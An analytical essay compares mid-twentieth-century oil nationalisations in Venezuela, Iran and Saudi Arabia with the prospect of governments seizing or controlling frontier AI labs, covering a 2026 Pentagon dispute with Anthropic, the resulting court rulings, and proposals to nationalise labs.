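Pumping becomes more expensive as reserves shrink, so a company that expects to stay will keep exploring. A company that expects to lose the field has little reason to look for more oil, and it will pump what it has faster. In one author's example, a company with 100 barrels in the ground and steady costs would pump 10 barrels a year for ten years. If it learned that its rights would end in two years, it would pump more than 10 barrels in each of those years, because any oil left behind would be worth nothing to it.

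Faster pumping can look like looting, and Çakır Melek suggests that it may push a government into the nationalisation the company feared.

The other main part of the model is the workforce. Production depends on reserves and labour:

*output = reserves^0.113 × labour^0.675*

In Çakır Melek's model, Venezuelan and foreign workers cannot easily replace each other. Çakır Melek also inferred from wages that a foreign production worker was about twice as productive as a Venezuelan one.

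Under these settings, output depends very heavily on foreign staff. The number of foreigners in the Venezuelan industry fell by 84 per cent between 1961 and 1975. An oilfield with 88 Venezuelan workers and 12 foreigners, roughly the proportions of 1957, would lose only a tenth of its workforce if its foreign staff fell by the same share. Its output would fall by about half, even with the same reserves and Venezuelan staff.

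In the model, the companies learn in 1961 that the takeover will begin in 1968. Their income tax then rises as it did in reality, from 46 per cent to 70 per cent by 1975. Hiring foreigners becomes steadily more expensive, until their numbers fall as far as they actually did. From 1974, a growing subsidy for Venezuelan wages represents the state's habit of hiring people as a political favour.

In the simulation, the companies cut exploration and put more effort into pumping. Output per worker rises because the exploration crews are gone, then falls as skilled foreigners leave and the state takes on more staff. The model accounts for about 80 per cent of the path of productivity from 1961 to 1980.

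Çakır Melek also used it to compare the industry's profits before and after the takeover under different assumptions:

| Version of the takeover | Profits afterwards (before = 100) |
|---|---|
| Expected, with higher taxes, fewer foreigners and favoured hiring | 35 |
| The same without higher taxes | 42 |
| Fewer foreigners only | 29 |
| Sudden, with all three changes | 43 |

The expected takeover cuts profits by 65 per cent. She describes this as the loss from 1961 to 1980, but the figure compares the industry's long-run position before and after the takeover rather than adding up profits over those twenty years.

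In Çakır Melek's model, a sudden takeover does more damage at first than an expected one because activity drops at once, but it cuts profits less in the long run, by 57 per cent. The long-run loss is probably smaller because the companies don't spend the preceding years neglecting exploration. But when she simulated a tax rise alone, the sudden and expected versions had similar long-run effects. She also left out boycotts and lawsuits, which a sudden seizure is more likely to provoke.

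The two middle rows show that output per worker and profit can move in opposite directions. Without the favoured hiring, productivity recovers but profit is 29 instead of 42. In the model, a state company that hires too many people looks inefficient but earns more than one that loses its foreign workers and doesn't replace them.

### What the model leaves open

The model shows what happens if skilled foreigners leave, but it doesn't explain why they left. Çakır Melek set the cost of hiring them so that their numbers would match the Venezuelan records. It is therefore less impressive that the model reproduces the decline in productivity, because one of the main causes, the loss of these workers, was built into it.

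She also had to choose how easily Venezuelans could replace foreigners, because the data were too poor to estimate it. She tested other values, and when replacement was easier, the model predicted that production would rise after nationalisation, but production did not rise. This supports her choice, but only if the rest of the model is right.

Her use of wages is also open to question. In the early 1930s a foreign driller in Venezuela earned 42.75 bolívares a day, while a Venezuelan driller earned 18. Part of that gap may reflect skill, but companies that reserved the best jobs and pay for foreigners would have produced a similar gap even without a difference in skill. If so, the model overstates the skill lost with each departing foreigner.

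Finally, the model holds the oil price constant. The real price roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, so Venezuela's oil income rose sharply even as its production declined. The 65 per cent is an estimate of the loss with prices unchanged, and Venezuelans at the time would not have seen their oil income fall by nearly that much.

Portillo, an economist at Venezuela's central bank, objects in *Oil nationalisations as protracted affairs* (2016) that Çakır Melek doesn't say how the companies learned about the nationalisation, and that they adjusted faster in reality than in her model. Portillo dates their expectation of nationalisation to 1958, when the government stopped leasing new fields, and so treats it as a 17-year process.

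Portillo estimated the difference between the price of oil and the cost of producing one more barrel. A company that is about to lose a field should keep increasing production until that difference disappears, since it gains nothing by leaving profitable oil in the ground. Portillo found a major shift after 1958, consistent with companies that expected to have much less time. This is separate evidence that the companies rushed to pump before they lost the fields, but it doesn't test whether the loss of foreign staff caused the decline that followed.

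### A larger share of a smaller profit

A government can still gain from a less productive industry, because it no longer shares the profit with a foreign company. But in Çakır Melek's comparison, a government that used to receive half of the profits would have had 50 before the takeover and 35 afterwards, a loss of 30 per cent.

How much a government gains from a takeover depends heavily on its earlier share of the profits. A government that already receives half comes out ahead if total profits fall by less than half. With a 65 per cent share, the break-even fall is 35 per cent, and with a 90 per cent share it is 10 per cent. Venezuela's share was over 65 per cent in the 1960s and about 90 per cent by the early 1970s, so it had little left to gain. Iran had far more to gain in the 1940s, when it received about a quarter of the revenue from its oil.

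Using statistics on many countries, Mahdavi (2020) finds in *NOCs, Oil Revenues, and Leadership Survival* that governments captured more of their oil revenue when they nationalised than when private firms ran the fields. Leaders who nationalised were also more likely to stay in office. This doesn't contradict Çakır Melek, because a state can take a larger share while the industry produces less than it otherwise would.

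Mahdavi examined Iran most closely. According to EBSCO's account, the National Iranian Oil Company took control of production and refining on 20 March 1973, and the foreign companies became its customers. *The Dynamics of Nationalization in Pahlavi Iran* (Mahdavi 2020) uses revenue projections from BP's archive to estimate what Iran would have earned without the change.

In 1974 and 1975, Iran's revenue was higher than it would otherwise have been. Mahdavi's *Power Grabs and Crude Decisions* (Harvard University) recounts that the shah signed a deal with France in June 1974 for a $1 billion advance payment on future oil. But most of the growth in Iran's oil income came from the price rise, so the comparison with BP's projections isolates the takeover's effect only to the extent that it accounts for the higher price.

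The gain was also fragile. In 1976 the foreign companies retaliated by blocking Iran from selling its oil on the world market. In the roundtable that Bauerle Danzman introduced, Weinthal observes that the shah controlled production but never controlled sales, and so could not keep profits stable. Duffield adds that the companies did not neutralise Iraq's takeover in the same way. Iran had also lost its buyers in 1951, when the damage was much greater and production at Abadan collapsed.

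In an interview for UC Santa Barbara's *Rigged States*, Mahdavi said that "even the best national oil companies can't compete at the highest end" with private multinationals. Insecure rulers may still accept this disadvantage in return for quick money.

### How efficient are state oil companies?

Several studies have compared state and private oil companies long after the takeovers. Research by Rice University's Baker Institute, reported by Hart Energy, found that government-held firms were on average 60 to 65 per cent as efficient as the private majors. State companies that had to sell fuel at subsidised prices were 35 per cent as efficient as similar private firms that did not.

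The subsidy result shows that these scores partly measure government pricing policy. If a state company has to sell half its output at home for a quarter of the world price, it will earn 37.5 per cent less than a private company selling the same amount, all at the world price, even if its engineers are just as good. The government's choice to give voters cheap petrol instead of collecting the money may be bad policy, but it isn't a technical failure.

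*Changes in the Operational Efficiency of National Oil Companies* (Hartley and Medlock, 2013) covers 61 companies from 2001 to 2009. It measures "revenue efficiency", roughly how much revenue a company earns from its resources compared with the best performers. State companies were generally less efficient, though they improved faster over the period. Much of their shortfall was consistent with governments giving them different goals, such as jobs or cheap fuel.

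*On Measuring the Performance of National Oil Companies (NOCs)*, a Stanford University paper, also reports that state companies extract oil and gas far less efficiently than international ones. It attributes this either to poor performance or to strategies that governments impose. The two are hard to separate statistically, and the difference may not matter to a finance minister. *Efficiency or Fiscal Revenue?* (2004) argues that private companies cannot match state companies at raising revenue for large oil exporters, even though state companies operate with a great deal of slack. This is plausible for a country with plentiful oil that is cheap to extract, where keeping all the profit can make up for considerable waste.

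Studies of the reverse process, privatisation, found gains in output and efficiency. Reason Foundation's *Privatizing oil companies* quotes a Cambridge University study of 60 share offerings by 28 state oil companies, which found that output rose by 40 per cent and the return on sales by 3.6 percentage points over the seven years around the first sale. Hartley and Medlock also found that partial privatisation increased efficiency. But governments have good reason to sell when a company is already growing and investors will pay more, so privatisation may not have caused all of these gains.

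Latin America offers a useful comparison because all its oil producers saw prices quadruple after 2002. Drilling and production rose in Brazil, Colombia and Peru, but drilling stagnated and production fell in Argentina, Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela. Brazil and Colombia had large state oil companies, but these competed with private firms, and an independent agency awarded the drilling rights. How a government runs the industry may therefore matter as much as whether it owns the main company.

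None of these efficiency scores covers accidents or maintenance, so a company that neglects both can look efficient for years.

### Aramco keeps its staff

Saudi Arabia took over its oil industry but kept most of the people who ran it. The state bought out Aramco's owners in stages: Exxon, Texaco and Chevron, which had each held 30 per cent, and Mobil, which had held 10 per cent. These companies went on managing and operating the fields, and foreigners still made up almost half of the workforce. Saudis moved into senior posts gradually. Ali al-Naimi, who had joined Aramco as a boy in the 1940s, became its first Saudi president in 1984.

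Çakır Melek contrasts Saudi Arabia with Venezuela, where the state took over with almost no foreign staff left and production fell. The comparison supports her argument about skills, but it is not a clean test. Saudi Arabia's fields were enormous and cheap to run, and she had no employment figures from which to calculate Saudi output per worker. Well over half of the rise in Saudi production between 1970 and 1980 also came before the state gained its majority in 1974.

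Saudi output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to less than 4 million in 1985 because the government held back production to support the price, not because Aramco's staff had lost their skills. The government could raise output again when it wanted to, and that ability is better evidence of skill than output in any single year.

### Venezuela's service contracts in 1976

Venezuela also tried to keep expertise. When PDVSA took over on 1 January 1976, it kept the old companies' organisations as separate subsidiaries, with Venezuelan managers who had learned the business there. It also signed contracts with the former owners, who supplied technical help for a fee and bought much of the oil.

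Production kept falling even though PDVSA was not short of money or staff. Oil employment grew by about 10 per cent a year from 1975 to 1979, and spending on exploration rose more than sixteenfold between 1975 and 1982. But wells drilled in search of new fields succeeded less often. In 1959, 25 of 73 found oil, compared with only 4 of 111 in 1985.

Çakır Melek takes this as a sign that the country had lost skills it could not buy back quickly. But the foreign companies might already have found most of the easy oil. She considers a similar possibility, that they had left only the difficult fields behind, and notes that new wells in known fields still had high success rates while total production did not recover. This fits a loss of know-how, but it also fits old fields that needed more wells each year to keep output steady.

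The contracts at least show that outside advice cannot make up for years of neglected exploration. By 1976 most of the foreign experts had been gone for a decade, and the contracts could not supply reserves that the companies had not looked for in the meantime.

### Why advance notice hurt Venezuela more than Saudi Arabia

Aramco's owners also had plenty of warning, because they knew after the 1972 participation agreement that the Saudi share would grow. If warning always did harm, Saudi Arabia should have suffered.

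The difference lies in what the owners expected to have afterwards. In Venezuela they could not get new concessions, and their equipment would pass to the state when their existing concessions ended, so they would lose any oil still in the ground. Aramco's owners expected to keep buying Saudi crude and earning money from running the fields, so oil that they left for later, or had yet to find, still had value to them.

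In Çakır Melek's example of the 100 barrels, the company rushes because it will get nothing from the third year onwards. If it knows it can still buy the oil on profitable terms in the third year, it has much less reason to empty the field in the first two. The Saudi state also shared the cost of new investment as it bought into Aramco, so the old owners did not have to pay the full cost of wells that someone else would soon own.

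Her results also suggest that the workforce matters. In her model, an expected tax rise does little to productivity by itself, and most of the damage comes when skilled foreigners leave. The Saudi purchase changed who received the profits without forcing those workers out, so it is compatible with her finding, provided the finding is about owners who expect to lose everything and staff who expect to leave. The Saudi record doesn't show that a gradual purchase would have saved Venezuela, where the companies had stopped investing years before the state was ready to buy.

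### The dismissals at PDVSA in 2003

By 2002 PDVSA had been a state company for more than 25 years, and its Venezuelan engineers were experienced. Production had started to recover in 1985, and the government let foreign firms back in during the 1990s. President Hugo Chávez wanted tighter control over the company and its money, but many of its managers resisted.

In December 2002 much of the staff of PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, joined a general strike against Chávez. Production fell from about 3 million barrels a day to well under 1 million. The strike collapsed in early 2003, and Chávez dismissed about 18,000 people, more than a third of the workforce. Many were managers, engineers or geologists.

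PDVSA restarted most of its wells within months, using the staff who had stayed, retired workers and contractors. Most outside estimates of production in the mid-2000s were around 2.5 million barrels a day, while the government reported more than 3 million. By the outside estimates, Venezuela permanently lost about half a million barrels a day. Damage to wells during the shutdown and lower investment afterwards probably caused some of that loss, so the dismissals can't account for all of it.

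The quick restart shows that a reduced staff could run existing equipment, much as the Iranians had kept theirs in working order after 1951. The people who planned new wells and managed ageing fields were harder to replace, and the effects of losing them would appear only over years. PDVSA then hired heavily, as the Algerian and Venezuelan state companies had done in the 1970s, and employed more than 100,000 people a decade later. Some of them worked in its new food business, but output per oil worker must still have fallen steeply.

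By 2020 Venezuela was producing only about half a million barrels a day. The dismissals were one cause among several. The government had also taken over more foreign projects in 2007, prices had crashed in 2014, and American sanctions had cut off buyers and equipment. In January 2026 President Trump wanted American companies to spend some $100 billion reviving the industry, according to The Akron Legal News. Many of the engineers PDVSA dismissed had long since taken jobs abroad, including in Colombia, where some helped develop heavy-oil fields like the ones they had left.

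## Do the conditions that led to oil seizures hold for AI labs?

No government has yet taken over a frontier lab. The American government may have come closest in February 2026, when it threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its models on the military's terms, but it ended up banning the company's products instead. This is a single, odd case, but it is the best test so far of whether the pressures that led to oil takeovers also apply to AI labs.

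### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When the trouble began, American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

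In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract.

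Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to work without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a company that endangers the military's supply chain is an odd one to force into military work. Amodei refused on 26 February.

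The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract.

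Michael, who wrote the main justification for the designation, argued that Anthropic could change how its models behaved, perhaps during a military operation, and that it wanted a say in operational decisions. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

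### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended the bans and one of the designations. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. Anthropic therefore lost its Pentagon work, while other agencies could keep using Claude, as MeriTalk explained. Defence contractors could also use it outside their military contracts.

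The final rulings divided in the same way:

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Military procurement law passed in 2010 | Federal supply-chain security law of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Was this punishment for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won | The designation stands |

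Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them, and that this violated its right to free speech. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models. Lin also found no legal basis for forbidding contractors to deal with the company. But she said the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

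In Washington, two of the three judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant under the broader 2018 law. Anthropic had shown that it could not access a model once the military had installed it. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". They also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, as she thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing limits the government disliked.

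The majority's reasoning about new versions is a fair answer on the technical point, but it would apply equally to every AI supplier, which worries the industry. CCIA, a computer industry trade association, calls the ruling troubling and warns of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

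On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

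### Was it like a concession dispute?

Like many disputes over oil concessions, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when a government decided that a contract gave a company too much control. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and money was hardly an issue. Iran's complaints against the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had also gone well beyond money.

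The Pentagon's bargaining position resembled Libya's in 1970 more than Iran's in 1951. Libya dealt with several companies and pressed the one that depended most on its oil. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the ban. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity.

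However, the Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, whereas oil states leased companies the right to drill. When a concession dispute ended in nationalisation, the state took the wells. The US government seized nothing from Anthropic, but it stopped buying from the company and tried to stop its own contractors from buying too. This is closer to Anglo-Iranian's boycott of Iranian oil, and Lin called the order to contractors a "secondary boycott".

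Anthropic would not have been nationalised if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. They would have changed what one customer could do with Claude, but Anthropic's owners would still have decided which models to train and whom to serve. The threat to use the Defense Production Act came closer to control of the company's operations, because the government might have used the act to dictate how Anthropic trained a model.

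### What American law allows

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can put government orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the act's reach in the government's dispute with Anthropic depended on what the government was demanding. It might have wanted Anthropic's existing model without the contract's restrictions, or a model retrained to drop its safeguards. A retrained model looks more like a new product and is harder to fit within the act, though the government could have replied that the act covers the development of critical technology.

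No court has settled the question, because the government never carried out the threat. The law firm Jones Walker says the allocation power has been largely untested since the Korean War. An expert quoted in the Air Force Times article *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that no president had used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or compel it to make a product it considered unsafe.

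The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A president also can't seize a company on his own authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, by 6 votes to 3, because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

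Congress could authorise the seizure of an AI lab, but the government would have to pay for it. The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which courts usually measure by market value. Unlike the Hull formula, it protects American owners as well as foreign ones. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, almost twice the roughly $200 billion the federal government spends on research and development each year.

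The parties would probably argue about the price as well. A lab's market value would fall as soon as investors thought a seizure likely. American courts generally disregard changes in value caused by the taking, but it would be hard to separate those changes from the usual swings in an AI company's value.

Regulating a lab costs the government much less than buying it. Courts seldom treat a rule that lowers a company's value as a taking, so the government can require safety tests or priority access without buying the lab. This gives an American government that wants control a strong financial reason to regulate a lab rather than own it. Many oil states had less reason to avoid ownership, because they could take the fields first and negotiate the payment for years afterwards.

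### How strong are the checks on the president?

In some studies, oil seizures were more common where rulers faced few checks on their power. The Anthropic dispute gives mixed evidence about how strong those checks are in the United States. A judge blocked the broadest measures within a month, and the government obeyed the order for more than five months while the case continued. That is more protection than an oil company could expect from the courts of most host countries.

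But the measures did damage before the court acted. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked it what the ban meant for them. The company estimated that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. If the appeals ruling stands, officials will also have a lawful way to exclude a lab that refuses their terms. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to give in to the defence secretary or risk the same label.

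Congress and the president can also enact a law quickly when they agree. The courts might then make the government pay the owners but still let it take control of the lab.

### The prize and the sunk investment

High oil prices were the most reliable predictor of nationalisation, and the price of an AI lab has risen much faster than the price of oil ever did. Anthropic's valuation rose about twentyfold in two years, from $18.5 billion in February 2024 to $380 billion in February 2026 (Grogan 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*).

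These figures are investors' guesses about future profits, whereas a jump in the oil price brought in cash at once. Grogan also points out that cloud companies invest in the labs and then earn much of the money back by selling them compute, which may inflate the valuations. In early 2026 jhallard, a former lab engineer, described the labs as far from profitable in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* A government that seized one would have to fund it, so the short-sighted ruler in the oil model, who takes a field to raise cash quickly, would have little to gain.

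The models' capabilities are a stronger motive for seizure. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding flaws in software, and gave it only to selected organisations. News reports soon said that the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, was using it, even though the president had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. This suggests that the model had strategic value, and shows that the government could use it without owning the company.

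The obsolescing bargain fits AI labs only in part. Labs have made very large commitments that they cannot easily reverse. According to jhallard, some have contracted to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of compute, expecting to keep raising money easily. A lab with such bills depends on its investors and customers, so a government that can frighten them has leverage over the lab even if someone else owns the data centres.

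In Vernon's account, the host government also gained bargaining power by learning the business. The American government is learning to test models, but testing a model is much easier than training one. An oil company had done its most valuable work once it had found and developed a field, while a lab has to keep producing new models. The lab's owners may lose bargaining power after investing, but its skilled staff keep theirs because they can resign, and California doesn't enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a rival.

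### Who feels cheated?

Americans can't accuse their own labs of being foreigners who take the country's wealth, as Iranians accused Anglo-Iranian.

The complaint has a domestic version, though. Labs trained their models largely on text the public had written, and OpenAI told the British government that it would be impossible to train modern systems without copyrighted material, as Grogan notes. A critic can therefore say that the labs built private fortunes from something that belonged to everyone. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the big AI companies.

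The Trump administration's resentment was about power. Trump called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company", and Hegseth complained of "unelected tech executives". This language resembles the nationalist speeches of oil history, with a political opponent in place of the foreigner. But the resentment led to a ban rather than a seizure, and a government angry with a company's politics may prefer to buy from a friendlier rival than to take over the company.

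### The example of other states, and China

Oil-producing countries copied one another's takeovers after they saw that the companies could no longer punish them. No government has seized a frontier AI lab, so there is no seizure to copy yet. Some governments have built their own labs, and Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point to public ones in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. These are more like Brazil's state oil agency of the 1930s, which followed foreign examples without expelling any companies.

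A rival's progress in AI could push a government towards seizing its labs more strongly than the rival's own seizures would. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that Washington and Beijing each see the other's closer ties with its labs as a sign of military intent, and may respond by tightening control of their own. Oil producers had less reason to fear one another's state companies.

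The article describes China's approach as steering labs before resorting to seizure. Officials can already influence a lab by registering its models, reviewing its security, allocating compute and directing state companies to work with it. These tools reduce their need to take formal ownership. Officials also need private firms' best engineers to stay. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the Chinese economy, but that general promise would not bind the government in a crisis.

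The Cairo Review suggests that Beijing might go further if a lab became indispensable while resisting official guidance, if a serious accident occurred, if a conflict broke out over Taiwan, or if an American breakthrough left China dependent on private firms. Even then, the article predicts that Beijing would tighten licensing and issue direct instructions before expropriating a lab.

### Fear of the technology

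Some people want to nationalise AI labs because they think AI might wipe out humanity, a motive that played no part in oil nationalisations. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

The labs have strengthened this argument. By holding Mythos back, Anthropic accepted that some models are too dangerous to sell like ordinary products. The Cairo Review considers this the central premise behind state control. In June 2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, because officials believed users could get round its safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify the restriction. The episode showed that it was unclear who had the authority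 to decide.

But fear of AI does not always lead people to support a takeover. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms partly because it feared what the government might do with AI. People who worry most about a careless company may want the state in charge, while those who worry about surveillance or autonomous weapons may want the company to be able to refuse the government's demands. Fear is also a better reason for the state to control which models get released than for it to own the companies that make them.

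### The bailout route

Governments usually seized oilfields when they were especially valuable. An AI lab might instead pass to the state because its value had collapsed.

In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders, a security expert and a data scientist, argued that the labs may never make lasting profits, because models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic had filed in June to go public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations, but investors had since grown more nervous about AI. If investors reject the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to keep them running.

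They would split each lab in two. The research side would become a public institution like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, while local or regional bodies would run the compute like a water or power utility. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and salaries would follow civil-service scales. Those scales look like a serious weakness, because the public lab would struggle to keep staff if surviving private rivals could pay them far more.

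jhallard describes a less deliberate route, the "bailout trap". In this scenario the government puts pressure on a lab, which frightens investors until the lab can no longer pay for the compute it has ordered. Its failure would hurt the cloud companies and the wider economy, so the government guarantees its debts and demands board seats in return. The government could end up with control that it had not planned to take.

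The US government has carried out this kind of takeover before. In 2008 it took nearly 80 per cent of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan, and in 2009 it took about 60 per cent of General Motors. It later sold both stakes. A bailout would also make the constitutional duty to compensate owners much less of an obstacle, since the owners of a failing company would be owed little.

But the argument depends on a collapse that has not happened. At the end of October, Ackerman still described the share sales as long expected. A lab might also fail because its models had fallen behind, and the government would then have much less reason to rescue it.

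### For, against and in between

People who want to nationalise the labs have different aims. Ackerman wants to take a dangerous technology away from "oligarchs". He objects to a draft bill backed by Anthropic that he says would let regulators block a model only if it could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Schneier and Sanders put more weight on the benefits of a public lab, which could be open about its methods, refuse advertising and avoid the waste of several companies training similar models.

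Both arguments make a stronger case against private owners than for the government that would replace them. In the Pentagon dispute, the officials who might run a nationalised lab had just tried to remove its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Schneier and Sanders want democratic oversight, but their proposal would need safeguards against a president who ignored that oversight.

Adam Thierer opposes government shareholdings in AI as well as full ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas officials who owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms and methods to support. He also fears for free speech. He thinks broad taxes and general regulations can deal with the real problems.

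The decline of several state oil industries gives Thierer some support, although Saudi Arabia's did well. His argument is weaker on the danger that worries Ackerman. Competition improves products quickly, but it also rewards a lab for releasing a model before a rival does. The more someone fears a dangerous release, the more likely they are to see competition as part of the problem rather than the solution.

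Other observers expect the government to gain control without taking ownership. The Cairo Review predicts that Washington will first require information about new models, then attach conditions to their release, and later draw the labs into classified work. An executive order in June took a small step in this direction by setting up a voluntary scheme for labs to give the government 30 days' early access to new models. Nationalisation would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. The article lists possible triggers, including a model with alarming new abilities, a training run that officials learned about too late, and heavy military dependence on the labs.

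This seems the most likely course, given the cost of buying a lab and how much the government can already obtain without doing so. But it may not be stable. If jhallard is right, pressure from officials could drive away a lab's researchers and investors, and a government that only wanted to influence the company might then have to rescue it.

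## What could a government seize from a foreign-owned lab?

Like Iran in 1951, a foreign government that hosts part of an American lab's business is dealing with a company whose owners, headquarters and most of its senior staff are in another country. But Iran had a complete oil industry on its soil, while AI companies keep much less abroad and often don't own what they use there.

### Who owns the assets abroad

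The largest American AI project abroad is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, about the output of five nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) judges that G42 probably owns the chips too. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

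The UAE owns the installations and a foreign company runs them, roughly as in Saudi Arabia in 1980, so the UAE has little left to nationalise there. A takeover would mean ending OpenAI's right to use the chips.

OpenAI's position in Norway is weaker still. When it announced Stargate Norway in July 2025, it planned only to be a customer. The site near Narvik was to belong to Nscale, a British company, and Aker, a Norwegian one. In March 2026 Aker agreed to exchange its half for shares in Nscale, which became the sole owner (Aker 2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI never signed a contract with Nscale and that Microsoft took the capacity instead. OpenAI told ITPro that it would use the site through Microsoft (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*).

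If Norway seized the Narvik site, it would be taking property from Nscale, a British company, so Britain rather than the United States could press a claim as the owner's home government.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, but its owner, Alphabet, is American. A British government that seized it would acquire the company, its offices and its employment contracts. Google runs its models in data centres around the world, so it could cut the London staff off from the weights and most of the compute. The researchers could also resign. English courts enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, which might keep them from joining a rival for some months but could not make them work for the state.

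Customer data mostly belong to the customers, but labs keep copies. Anthropic, for example, holds Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. A host government that took over a data centre could read whatever the operator stored there, unless the operator had encrypted it and kept the keys elsewhere. The home government may also have access. Yew and colleagues point out that the US CLOUD Act can require American cloud companies to hand over data to the US government.

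### A seized data centre, from the first day to the second year

Suppose a state takes over a 200-megawatt data centre, the size of the first phase in Abu Dhabi, where a foreign company owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that this phase will cost $7.6 billion and provide as much computing power as 253,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Suppose also that 8 per cent of the chips fail each year and the state can't replace them. The failure rate is invented, and the other figures in the first row are calculated from it.

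| | First day | After three months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in H100s | 253,000 | 248,000 | 214,000 |
| Models | Open-weight models, and perhaps a copy of the lab's | Open-weight models | Whatever others have published since |
| Software | Up to date | Missing some security fixes | Increasingly unable to run new programs |
| A seized oilfield, for comparison | Working wells and perhaps a refinery | Full storage tanks, if nobody will buy | Working equipment, with the unsold oil still underground |

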